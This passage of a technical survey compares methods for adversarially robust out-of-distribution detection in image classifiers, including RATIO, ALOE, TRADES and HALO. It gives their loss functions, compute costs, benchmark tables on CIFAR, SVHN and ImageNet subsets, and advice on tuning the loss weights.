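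An altered outlier only has to stay outside all the classes, so its budget can usually be larger. RATIO uses a budget of 1.0 for outliers on the small images and 7.0 on restricted ImageNet, two to four times its in-distribution budgets. ALOE uses the same budget for in-distribution images and outliers. As with ACET, a large outlier budget is risky when some outliers are close to a class. On CIFAR-100, RATIO often produced distorted images when Augustin and colleagues changed pictures towards "girl", "woman", "boy" or "man". They suspect this is partly because the outlier set contains many pictures of people, and the classifier is trained to give all classes equal probability around those pictures too.

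### The cost in gradient passes

The attacks take up most of the computation, since each PGD step adds a forward and backward pass. The table gives the number of these passes in one training step on CIFAR-10, where each pass covers 128 images.

| Training | Labelled images | Outliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outlier exposure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| ACET | 1 | 21–41 | 22–42 |
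| RATIO | 8 | 21–41 | 29–49 |

RATIO takes roughly four to six times as much compute as adversarial training, almost entirely because of the long attacks on outliers. This is why the outlier attack on restricted ImageNet had only ten steps.

ALOE needs less computation because its small attack budget requires only two attack steps, which makes three passes per image including the update. Each batch has 64 labelled images and 128 outliers, so ALOE does nine times the computation of ordinary training and three times that of adversarial training on the same 64 images. With an attack budget of 4/255, it needs five attack steps, which doubles the computation. Neither method slows the classifier down after training.

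### RATIO's results

Augustin and colleagues tested RATIO on four datasets. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, or 3.5 for restricted ImageNet. For worst-case AUROC, they attacked only the OOD images, with budgets of 1.0 and 7.0 respectively. This attack used an adaptive form of PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. All figures below are percentages. The number in brackets is the difference in percentage points from adversarial training with the same ε<sub>in</sub>. The AUROCs for restricted ImageNet are averages over five OOD collections.

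| Dataset and ε<sub>in</sub> | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | Worst-case AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 93.5 (−0.5) | 70.5 (+5.5) | 95.0 (+2.3) | 84.3 (+42.3) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91.1 (+0.3) | 73.3 (+2.9) | 95.6 (+6.7) | 83.6 (+26.2) |
| SVHN, 0.25 | 96.8 (+0.1) | 64.8 (+1.8) | 99.9 (+2.9) | 97.5 (+49.2) |
| SVHN, 0.5 | 94.3 (−0.1) | 68.4 (+0.3) | 99.8 (+8.8) | 97.5 (+46.4) |
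| CIFAR-100, 0.25 | 74.4 (−1.4) | 42.4 (+5.1) | 86.9 (+7.5) | 54.5 (+29.7) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 69.2 (−1.4) | 45.6 (+2.4) | 87.0 (+11.4) | 55.5 (+25.6) |
| Restricted ImageNet, 1.75 | 95.5 (0.0) | 43.0 (+6.3) | 98.1 (+12.3) | 94.1 (+76.2) |
| Restricted ImageNet, 3.5 | 93.9 (+0.4) | 49.2 (+1.5) | 97.6 (+13.8) | 94.2 (+55.3) |

Training on attacked outliers improved both detection measures in every row, as intended. More surprisingly, it also improved robust accuracy in every row, while clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, RATIO with ε<sub>in</sub> = 0.5 also had higher clean and robust accuracy than a network Augustin and colleagues trained with TRADES (90.9% clean, 71.0% robust), so the gain there isn't due to a weak baseline.

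RATIO's worst-case AUROC was also slightly higher than ACET's, at 84.3% against 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% against 96.0% on SVHN. The SVHN comparison is fairer because both methods used the same network there. Nearly all of the difference came from attacked noise images, on which RATIO scored 85.7% and ACET 76.8%. Both scored almost 100% on attacked photographs, so attacking the in-distribution images could improve those scores very little.

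### Why robust accuracy might rise

One of the two explanations that Augustin and colleagues give for the higher robust accuracy is that attacked outliers teach the network to ignore meaningless patterns. They explain ACET's robust accuracy the same way.

Their other explanation is that RATIO has more training data. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so robust accuracy on test images falls late in training. RATIO uses twice as many images per step. The in-distribution images and the outliers have different targets, but both train the network to keep its output constant when an image changes slightly. RATIO's robustness was highest at the end of training, as expected if the extra data reduces overfitting.

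No experiment in the paper separates the two explanations. However, overfitting late in training cannot explain the whole gain, because Augustin and colleagues used early stopping based on robust accuracy under a short attack. More data could still have raised the best robust accuracy reached during training. They measured robust accuracy for early stopping on the test images, which probably makes the figures for adversarial training slightly too high.

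The larger budget for outliers may also contribute. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose most under attacks that went well beyond the in-distribution training budget:

| Attack | Adversarial, 0.25 | RATIO, 0.25 | Adversarial, 0.5 | RATIO, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 65.0 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 73.3 |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 20.8 | 34.2 | 38.2 | 44.1 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.3 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 37.7 |

With ε<sub>in</sub> = 0.25, RATIO's advantage was 5.5 points at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 13.3 points at 1.0. Training a network to ignore changes of length 1.0 to outliers may also teach it to ignore some changes of that length to in-distribution images. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with a smaller outlier budget would test this, but Augustin and colleagues used a budget of 1.0 throughout.

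RATIO increased robust accuracy much less on SVHN. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the poor match between tiny web images and house numbers. That fits both of their explanations, since images unlike digits would teach the network little about meaningless patterns in digits or about how to classify digits.

### What joint training still costs

RATIO does not remove the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. With ε<sub>in</sub> = 0.25, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.6 points below that of an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the loss was 7.1 points at the same ε<sub>in</sub> and 12.3 points with ε<sub>in</sub> = 0.5. On restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues saw an unexpected drop in clean accuracy, so they added 128 unaltered labelled images to each batch. The table's results include this change, and the adversarially trained networks had the same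 number of unaltered images.

Outlier exposure remained better at recognising unaltered OOD images on three of the four datasets. The difference in AUROC was about one point on CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 outlier exposure reached 91.9%, compared with 87.0% for RATIO. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also higher, at 81.4% to RATIO's 69.2%. Outlier exposure is therefore the better choice on CIFAR-100 if nobody is going to attack the classifier.

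RATIO's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher than the ordinary network's because it did better on classroom photographs and uniform noise. It did not improve on the more difficult OOD images. With ε<sub>in</sub> = 0.25, its AUROC was 91.6% on CIFAR-100 images, the same as the ordinary network's, and 91.3% on ImageNet photographs, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network. When CIFAR-100 was the training data and CIFAR-10 supplied the OOD images, the ordinary network scored 81.1%, the adversarially trained one 76.0% and RATIO 73.2%, so joint training lowered the AUROC more than adversarial training alone did.

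The worst-case averages also include noise, on which RATIO does very well. For CIFAR-100 with ε<sub>in</sub> = 0.25, RATIO averaged 54.5% over all six collections, but scored 97.5% on uniform noise and only 28.9% on CIFAR-10 images. Without the two kinds of noise, the average falls to 40.5%, which is worse than chance. The same average for the CIFAR-10 classifier is 79.2%, so RATIO gave useful protection against attacked real images on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

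Augustin and colleagues found outliers on which an attack could raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence in a class to 100% without adding any recognisable features of that class. They report that such cases occurred with all the networks they tested.

### ALOE's experiments

In the ALOE experiments, Chen and colleagues attacked in-distribution and OOD test images at once. The attack targets the detector by making the output as uniform as possible on in-distribution images and as concentrated as possible on OOD images. Augustin and colleagues did not test attacks on in-distribution images that target the detector.

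Chen and colleagues trained DenseNets, with tiny images as outliers, and averaged AUROC over six OOD collections. Their attack used ten PGD steps and a main budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 setting. They also trained a version they call AOE, attacking the labelled images but not the outliers. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | AUROC, both groups attacked |
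|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.1 | 25.4 | 91.6 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.6 | 28.9 | 98.5 | 25.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 93.0 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOE | 93.4 | 78.6 | 97.8 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 93.9 | 84.0 | 98.3 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.3 | 7.3 | 71.9 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 74.5 | 7.8 | 87.7 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 70.6 | 54.6 | 71.8 | 41.3 |
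| CIFAR-100 | AOE | 72.6 | 53.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 71.6 | 56.0 | 83.7 | 61.2 |

On CIFAR-10, ALOE almost matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training, the robust accuracy of adversarial training and the AUROC of outlier exposure. Its AUROC under attack was the highest of the five. As with RATIO, the results on CIFAR-100 were worse. ALOE lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy, and its AUROC was 4 points below that of outlier exposure.

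AOE differs from ALOE only in leaving the outliers unaltered, so comparing the two shows the effect of attacking the outliers during training. Attacking them raised the AUROC under attack by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 points on CIFAR-100. These gains are better estimates of that effect than the 58.4-point improvement in the paper's abstract, which compares ALOE with outlier exposure when both use ODIN. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the gain over AOE was only 0.6 points, from 98.4% to 99.0%.

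Adding unaltered outliers to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.8% to 78.6%, and attacking those outliers, as ALOE does, raised it back to 84.0%. Extra images alone were therefore not enough to improve robustness. But ALOE did not clearly improve on adversarial training either. It was 1.4 points better on CIFAR-100, 0.8 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points worse on GTSRB. Its smaller outlier budget may explain why it did not show a clear gain in robust accuracy like RATIO's, but the two methods also differ in network, weight λ and type of budget.

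A detector with a good AUROC under attack can still perform poorly at a fixed threshold. When Chen and colleagues attacked both in-distribution and OOD images, ALOE's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.5% to 54.0%, so the detector accepted more than half the attacked OOD images. On CIFAR-100 it accepted 92.0%. Adding ODIN reduced these figures to 41.6% and 88.5%, but the attack targeted the ordinary softmax output instead of ODIN's score, so part of that improvement may disappear under a better attack.

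Larger budgets reduced ALOE's performance on CIFAR-10 considerably:

| Budget | AUROC, both groups attacked (%) | FPR95, both groups attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.3 | 54.0 |
| 2/255 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| 3/255 | 73.5 | 83.1 |
| 4/255 | 75.5 | 82.5 |

Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, and the slight improvement at 4/255 suggests that differences of a couple of points may come from chance or an imperfect attack. They did not test the usual 8/255. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) later tested ALOE and AOE as baselines. Lyons Keenan and colleagues designed HALO to resist attacks on both classification and detection.

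Chen and colleagues also tested ALOE on in-distribution images attacked to change the predicted label instead of the detection score. With a threshold set to reject 5% of in-distribution images, ALOE rejected 8.9% of these attacked CIFAR-10 images. They consider this correct, because an attacked image of a horse is still in-distribution. The detector will therefore not catch most images whose predicted label an attack has changed, so the system depends on the classifier's robust accuracy for them.

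### An extra class for outliers

Instead of training towards equal probabilities, a network can have one more output for "none of these". Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, trained such a network on attacked outliers before RATIO and ALOE appeared. They call the extra output a background class. Their loss is

$$\alpha\,\tilde L(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde L(x', \text{background}),$$

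where *x* is a labelled image, *x*′ is an outlier, and α sets the balance between them. The loss *L̃* is itself a weighted average of the cross-entropy on the unaltered image and on an attacked copy. The attack on an outlier lowers the probability of "background", just as the attack on a horse lowers the probability of "horse".

With this change, the system rejects an image when "background" has the largest probability, so it needs no confidence threshold. The outlier loss can also fall to zero, whereas the loss for uniform targets never falls below log *K*. If an outlier gets 20% for "background", its loss is −log 0.2 = 1.609, and the update mainly raises the "background" logit.

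Sehwag and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used 5,000 outliers from a single source, as many as there are training images in each CIFAR-10 class. Their test attack used the same budget and tried to make the network assign each OOD image a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 label. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last column is for the same attack on CIFAR-10 images.

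| Outliers in training | ImageNet | VOC12 | Internet photographs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 54.9 | 46.3 | 22.9 |
| MNIST | 42.9 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 24.4 |
| ImageNet | 7.4 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| VOC12 | 15.8 | 32.2 | 33.1 | 23.6 |
| Internet photographs | 39.1 | 54.5 | 0.9 | 23.2 |
| All four | 8.6 | 31.6 | 1.3 | 21.1 |

With only 5,000 ImageNet photographs in training, the attack's success rate on other ImageNet photographs fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. The protection transferred partly to VOC12 and internet photographs. Training on internet photographs gave almost perfect protection on that source but little on the others, so a low success rate on the training source is weak evidence of a low rate on other OOD images. In the last row, the network had a separate background class for each of the four sources.

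The extra class reduced performance on in-distribution images only slightly. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1 point with one outlier source and 3.1 points with all four, and the success rate of attacks on CIFAR-10 images hardly changed.

These success rates probably understate how often attacked OOD images were accepted. If an attack targets "horse" and the network predicts "deer", the attack counts as a failure, although the system has accepted an image it should have rejected. The protection also weakened quickly when perturbations exceeded the size used in training. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on 39.1% of ImageNet photographs, even with ImageNet outliers in training, and on 84.8% of VOC12 photographs.

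Karunanayake and colleagues group this method with others that train outliers towards the uniform distribution, but the loss above uses the background label. They correctly describe a later method, ATOM (Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining), as having an extra class. ATOM attacks half the outliers it selects for training and uses the probability of the extra class as its detection score. Sehwag and colleagues did not train a version of their network with uniform targets, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra class works better.

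## Balancing clean performance against performance under attack

On CIFAR-10, RATIO and ALOE train only on attacked images, so the main way to recover clean accuracy is to shrink the perturbation budget. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, controls the balance more directly by separating the loss on the unaltered image from a penalty on how far an attack moves the output, with a weight to balance the two. HALO (Helper-based AdversariaL OOD detection) splits the loss the same way for both in-distribution images and outliers.

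### How TRADES splits the loss

An attacked image can get a wrong label for two reasons. The classifier may mislabel it even without an attack, or it may label it correctly but so close to a boundary between classes that a change within the budget carries it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the shares of such images the natural error and the boundary error. Together they make up the robust error:

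$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Clean performance and performance under attack can conflict. Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but it has a robust error of 100% because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same label has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

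TRADES minimises

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term of Zhang and colleagues' loss reduces the natural error. The second penalises the largest difference an attack can make to the predicted probabilities, which pushes the decision boundaries away from the images. For two classes, they derive the loss from an upper bound on the gap between the robust error and the lowest possible natural error. They extend it heuristically to more classes.

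With the same three classes (horse, deer and dog), the network might give an unaltered horse image probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which an attack changes to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first term of the loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105, and the divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.241. Raising β from 1 to 6 increases the loss from 0.346 to 1.549, nearly all of which then comes from the divergence term.

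The second term doesn't use the label. If the network classifies the horse as a deer both with and without the attack, this term is close to zero and only the first term corrects the mistake. The attack has to start from a small random change to the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered image.

Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255):

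| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Increasing β gains the most accuracy under attack, relative to the clean accuracy lost, when β is small. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 gained about 18 points under attack and lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 gained 6 points and lost 5.3. On the wide network that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for their adversarial training. With β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under PGD.

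### When TRADES only appears robust

PGD can badly overestimate the robustness of a TRADES network. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed. A normal run had 53.6% clean accuracy, 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. An unstable run had 55.9%, 28.7% and 10.4%, respectively. Selecting a network by clean accuracy and PGD accuracy would therefore favor the unstable run, although its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half that of the normal run.

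In the unstable run, AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack succeeded much more often than PGD. This is a sign of gradient masking, where the loss around an image is so uneven that its gradients are a poor guide for an attack. Li and colleagues suspect that the penalty causes the masking, because it is lower when the training attack fails to change the network's output, and training can lower it by making the gradients misleading.

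They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, these were the numbers of unstable runs out of ten:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the instability at β = 3 with a batch size of 128, but not at β = 1. Training was much more stable on CIFAR-10, where, with a batch size of 256, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none were at higher values of β.

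Li and colleagues also found a fix that works during training. After each epoch, they measure how close the attack on validation images has come to a maximum of the loss. If the attack has stopped far short of one, they add Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs.

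### HALO's loss function

Lyons Keenan and colleagues apply TRADES to both groups of images. For outliers, equal probabilities take the place of the correct label. With 𝒰 for the uniform distribution, HALO's loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{labelled}}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta_1 \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) - \gamma \log p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x)\Big] \\ &+ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,\mathcal{U}\big) + \beta_2 \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x'+\delta)\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

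The weight β₁ sets the penalty for attacks on in-distribution images, and β₂ does the same for outliers. η multiplies the whole outlier part, so the penalty for attacks on outliers has a total weight of ηβ₂. The last weight, γ, applies to the helper example *x̃*.

The helper example comes from Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. HALO takes the change δ that the attack found and applies it at double strength:

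$$\tilde x = x + 2\delta, \qquad \tilde y = \arg\max_k\, p^{\text{std}}_k(x+\delta)$$

Here *p*<sup>std</sup> is the output of an ordinary network trained beforehand. If the attack raised a pixel's value from 120 to 128, its value in the helper example is 136. If the ordinary network labels the attacked horse image "deer", the target for the helper example is also "deer".

Adversarial training tends to push class boundaries further from the images than the perturbation budget ε requires, which lowers clean accuracy. The β₁ penalty keeps the output stable up to ε, and the helper term discourages the network from extending that stability to 2ε by teaching it, for example, that a slightly altered horse is a deer.

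The next table continues the example with three classes and the default weights (β₁ = β₂ = 3, γ = 0.5, η = 2). The network gives "deer" a probability of 0.4 for the helper example. For an unaltered image of a house number, it gives the three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an attack changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, unaltered | 0.105 | 1 | 0.105 |
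| Horse, effect of the attack | 0.241 | 3 | 0.722 |
| Horse, helper example | 0.916 | 0.5 | 0.458 |
| House number, unaltered | 0.010 | 2 | 0.019 |
| House number, effect of the attack | 0.227 | 6 | 1.364 |

The total is 2.67. More than half comes from the attack on the house number image, although the network's confidence on the unaltered image was already suitably low.

Both attacks maximise the same divergence but have opposite effects. A trained network is confident on an unaltered image of a horse, so the attack makes its output less certain or moves it to another class. The network's output on an outlier is nearly uniform, so the attack has to concentrate it on fewer classes.

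The theory behind TRADES supports this loss only loosely. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace the classifier in the two-class derivation with a detector that uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The derivation then leads to a penalty on changes in entropy, but HALO penalises changes in the whole output. This substitution is reasonable because the entropy stays the same if the output does, but it is still a heuristic, and the bound for TRADES does not apply to HALO.

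### A test in two dimensions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues built a problem with two-dimensional inputs to check whether training needs both kinds of attack. Each class fills one square with sides of length 3, and the outliers fill two more squares of the same size. An attacker may move a point by up to 1.5 along each axis. The squares are far enough apart that a classifier can, in principle, handle every attacked point correctly.

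Four small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, were trained on 1,000 points from each class and 1,000 outliers. All four used outlier exposure. The detector rejected any point with confidence below 90%.

| Attacks in training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Every unaltered point correct, but attacks cross both the class boundary and the detection boundary |
| In-distribution points | Correct labels throughout the region that attacked in-distribution points can reach, but some attacked outliers pass as familiar |
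| Outliers | Protection against attacks on outliers, but not against attacks on in-distribution points |
| Both | Both boundaries hold against all permitted attacks |

"All" is slightly too strong. Attacks can move points of the two classes into regions that touch along a line. A continuous network can't be 90% confident in one class on one side of that line and 90% confident in the other class immediately across it, so it must wrongly reject a narrow strip of points along the line.

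The experiment shows that robustness to one attack does not bring robustness to the other, even when the problem has a good solution. But the test outliers come from the same squares as the training outliers, so the experiment cannot show whether the protection extends to unfamiliar kinds of OOD input.

### The CIFAR-10 benchmark

Lyons Keenan and colleagues then compared HALO with six other methods on CIFAR-10. ATOM, with its extra class for outliers, was one of them. OSAD adds layers that remove noise from the network's features, and ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) uses a separate network as the detector. The basic network was a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the outliers were ImageNet-type photographs from a collection called TIN597. The test attack used 40 PGD steps. These are the AUROCs, in per cent, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD images:

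| Training | Unaltered | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| ATOM | 91.39 | 3.33 | 49.76 | 0.11 |
| TRADES | 71.74 | 57.33 | 58.60 | 44.45 |
| ALOE | 73.78 | 50.80 | 53.70 | 31.93 |
| OSAD | 74.54 | 51.77 | 54.86 | 33.23 |
| ATD | 80.11 | 53.64 | 60.49 | 34.95 |
| HALO | 83.44 | 66.86 | 67.51 | 48.85 |

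HALO's clean AUROC was 7 points lower than outlier exposure's, but HALO had the best result under every attack. When the attacker could alter both groups of images, that best result was 48.85%, slightly worse than chance, so even the best of these detectors is useless against such an attacker for OOD images this similar to CIFAR-10. Lyons Keenan and colleagues regard that attacker as the more speculative case, and HALO scored about 67% when only one group was attacked.

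The other OOD collections were easier. When both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked, HALO's AUROC was 55.02% on Places365 scenes, 57.39% on TinyImageNet, 61.92% on SVHN and 70.62% on textures. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 57.3% of the other without an attack and 84.0% when both groups were attacked.

A separate experiment measured accuracy and the contribution of each part of the loss. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the loss weights so that most networks had a robust accuracy of about 47.6% under AutoAttack, which makes the other results easier to compare. The figures are averages over three runs, and the AUROCs are also averaged over the six OOD datasets.

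| Training | β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | AUROC, unaltered (%) | AUROC, both attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 80.57 | 47.98 | 71.94 | 46.26 |
| HAT | 3 | 83.64 | 47.62 | 76.34 | 43.73 |
| HALO without the helper | 6 | 83.40 | 47.10 | 90.21 | 58.83 |
| HALO | 3 | 84.22 | 47.55 | 92.04 | 60.41 |
| HALO with a helper for outliers too | 3 | 83.85 | 42.84 | 90.89 | 51.13 |

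Most of the improvement comes from the outliers. Adding them to TRADES with the same β raised the clean AUROC by 18 points and the AUROC under attack by 12.6. Adding the helper term and lowering β together raised each by less than 2 more points. A helper term for the outliers made every measure worse, possibly because OOD test images differ from the training outliers and the network needs the wider margin around them.

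HALO's clean accuracy of 84.22% is still a long way below the 95% or so of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

Gradient masking does not seem to explain HALO's results on CIFAR-10. When both groups of images were attacked and detection used the plain confidence score, PGD lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images to 45.48%. Square Attack, adapted to target the detector, lowered it only to 68.56%, and images altered to fool ATD lowered it to 69.15%. If masked gradients were weakening PGD, the other two attacks would probably have lowered the AUROC further.

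### ALOE against TRADES, and HALO against ATD

In the benchmark, TRADES beat ALOE even though TRADES trains without outliers and ALOE trains on attacks against both in-distribution and OOD images, as recommended in the two-dimensional test. When both groups were attacked, ALOE had a lower AUROC on five of the six OOD collections and averaged 35.9%, against 46.1% for TRADES. ALOE had the higher average only on unaltered images, at 76.5% to 72.0%.

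Attack size may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues had mainly used a budget of 1/255. In the HALO experiments with models trained on CIFAR-100 and a budget of 8/255, ALOE scored below TRADES on all five OOD collections, though by only 0.01 points on SVHN. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet, they reduced the budget to 2/255, and ALOE scored above TRADES on four of the five. This is only suggestive, because the training datasets also differed.

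The form of the loss probably matters too. Like ALOE, HALO without the helper term trains on both attacks, but it averaged 58.83%, far above ALOE. It differs from ALOE mainly in keeping a separate term for the unaltered images, though its weights are also different. Training on both attacks therefore seems necessary for good protection but does not guarantee it.

The other awkward result is on MNIST, where ATD had an AUROC of 99.57% on unaltered digits and 95.46% with both groups attacked, compared with 92.33% and 77.10% for HALO. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that ATD's unstable training overfitted the detector to this simple dataset, but that is hard to accept as it stands because MNIST was not part of the training data. The result was not a lucky run either, since ATD scored 99.43% and 95.92% when they trained it again with additional labelled images.

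A more likely explanation is that white digits on a black background are easy to separate using ATD's features but harder using a robust classifier's confidence. TRADES was barely better than chance on unaltered MNIST images, at 51.55%. MNIST has a large effect on the averages, especially ATD's. With both groups attacked, excluding MNIST from the six collections lowered ATD's average from 48.9% to 39.6% and HALO's from 61.8% to 58.8%.

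HALO's lead over ATD also shrank when both had extra data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added 500,000 web images that another classifier had given CIFAR-10 labels. On CIFAR-100, with both in-distribution and OOD images attacked, ATD improved from 34.95% to 44.66%, but HALO only from 48.85% to 49.39%. When only the OOD images were attacked, ATD beat HALO on scenes from Places365, 76.06% to 74.14%.

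### Harder and easier training data

HALO's advantage on CIFAR-10 does not carry over fully to harder datasets. Trained on CIFAR-100, it reached 60.54% clean accuracy and an average AUROC of 77.24% on unaltered images, nearly 8 points higher than TRADES. When both groups were attacked, however, HALO's average AUROC was 30.05% and TRADES's was 30.04%. HALO's AUROC was also well below chance on TinyImageNet when both groups were attacked, despite the smaller attack budget.

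The number of classes explains only part of this. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With both groups attacked, the average AUROC was 35.9% with 25 classes and 30.3% with all 100. Even the 25-class result was far below the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes but ten times as many training images in each.

German traffic signs were much easier. With textures as the OOD images and an attack budget of 8/255, HALO scored 99.75% without an attack and 94.25% when both the signs and the textures were attacked, while ATD scored 97.93% and 81.00%. Textures look nothing like road signs, so this result is weak evidence of how either method would handle unfamiliar signs.

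### Setting the four weights

Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied one weight at a time on CIFAR-10, starting from the defaults and averaging over three runs.

| Weight | Default | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| β (β₁ and β₂ together) | 3 | More robust accuracy and a better AUROC with both groups attacked; lower clean accuracy and clean AUROC |
| η | 2 | Better AUROC with and without attacks; slightly lower clean and robust accuracy |
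| γ | 0.5 | No steady trend; 0.5 gave the best robust accuracy and AUROC under attack |

β has the largest influence and is the weight to tune first. The right value depends on the attacks that the system is likely to face. With both groups attacked, β = 6 gave a better AUROC than 3, but with only one group attacked it was worse, probably because it had already lowered the clean AUROC. If an attacker can alter only one kind of image, 3 is therefore the better starting point.

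η comes next. A designer who cares more about rejecting unfamiliar images than about the last point or so of accuracy can raise it. γ matters less and can stay at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, although 0.2 worked better for CIFAR-100.

Tuning β₁ and β₂ separately is hardly worth the effort. The best pair for attacks on in-distribution images (β₁ = 3, β₂ = 2) had an average AUROC of 77.99% under those attacks, compared with 77.58% when both weights were 3. For attacks on OOD images, the best pair (β₁ = 2, β₂ = 5) reached 80.73%, compared with 80.14%. These small gains are probably overstated, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the pairs using the same OOD collections they report results on. Very unequal weights made both kinds of robustness worse.

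Because TRADES can be unstable, low values of β call for caution, especially when there are many classes. HALO's usual settings on CIFAR-100 include a β of 2.5 or 3 and batches of 128 labelled images, and Li and colleagues found that TRADES often failed with these settings. They did not test HALO, whose outliers and changing learning rate may make a difference. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with only one gradient-based part of AutoAttack. That part alone overestimated the robust accuracy of the unstable TRADES network, giving 18.9% when the true figure was at most 10.4%.

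Anyone tuning HALO on such data should therefore train with several seeds and run Square Attack on each network before comparing weights. If accuracy is much higher under PGD than under Square Attack, a higher β, a larger batch or a lower learning rate may help. A full run on CIFAR-10 takes about 75 minutes on one Nvidia H100, so a small search over β and η is practical.

### Smoothing the loss instead of weighting it

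Another approach tries to improve detection on clean and attacked inputs together, without weighting one against the other. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) observe that adversarial training makes the loss change sharply when the network's parameters change a little, and argue that this spoils the features a detector relies on. Their method, SaGD, smooths the loss during training and uses no outliers.

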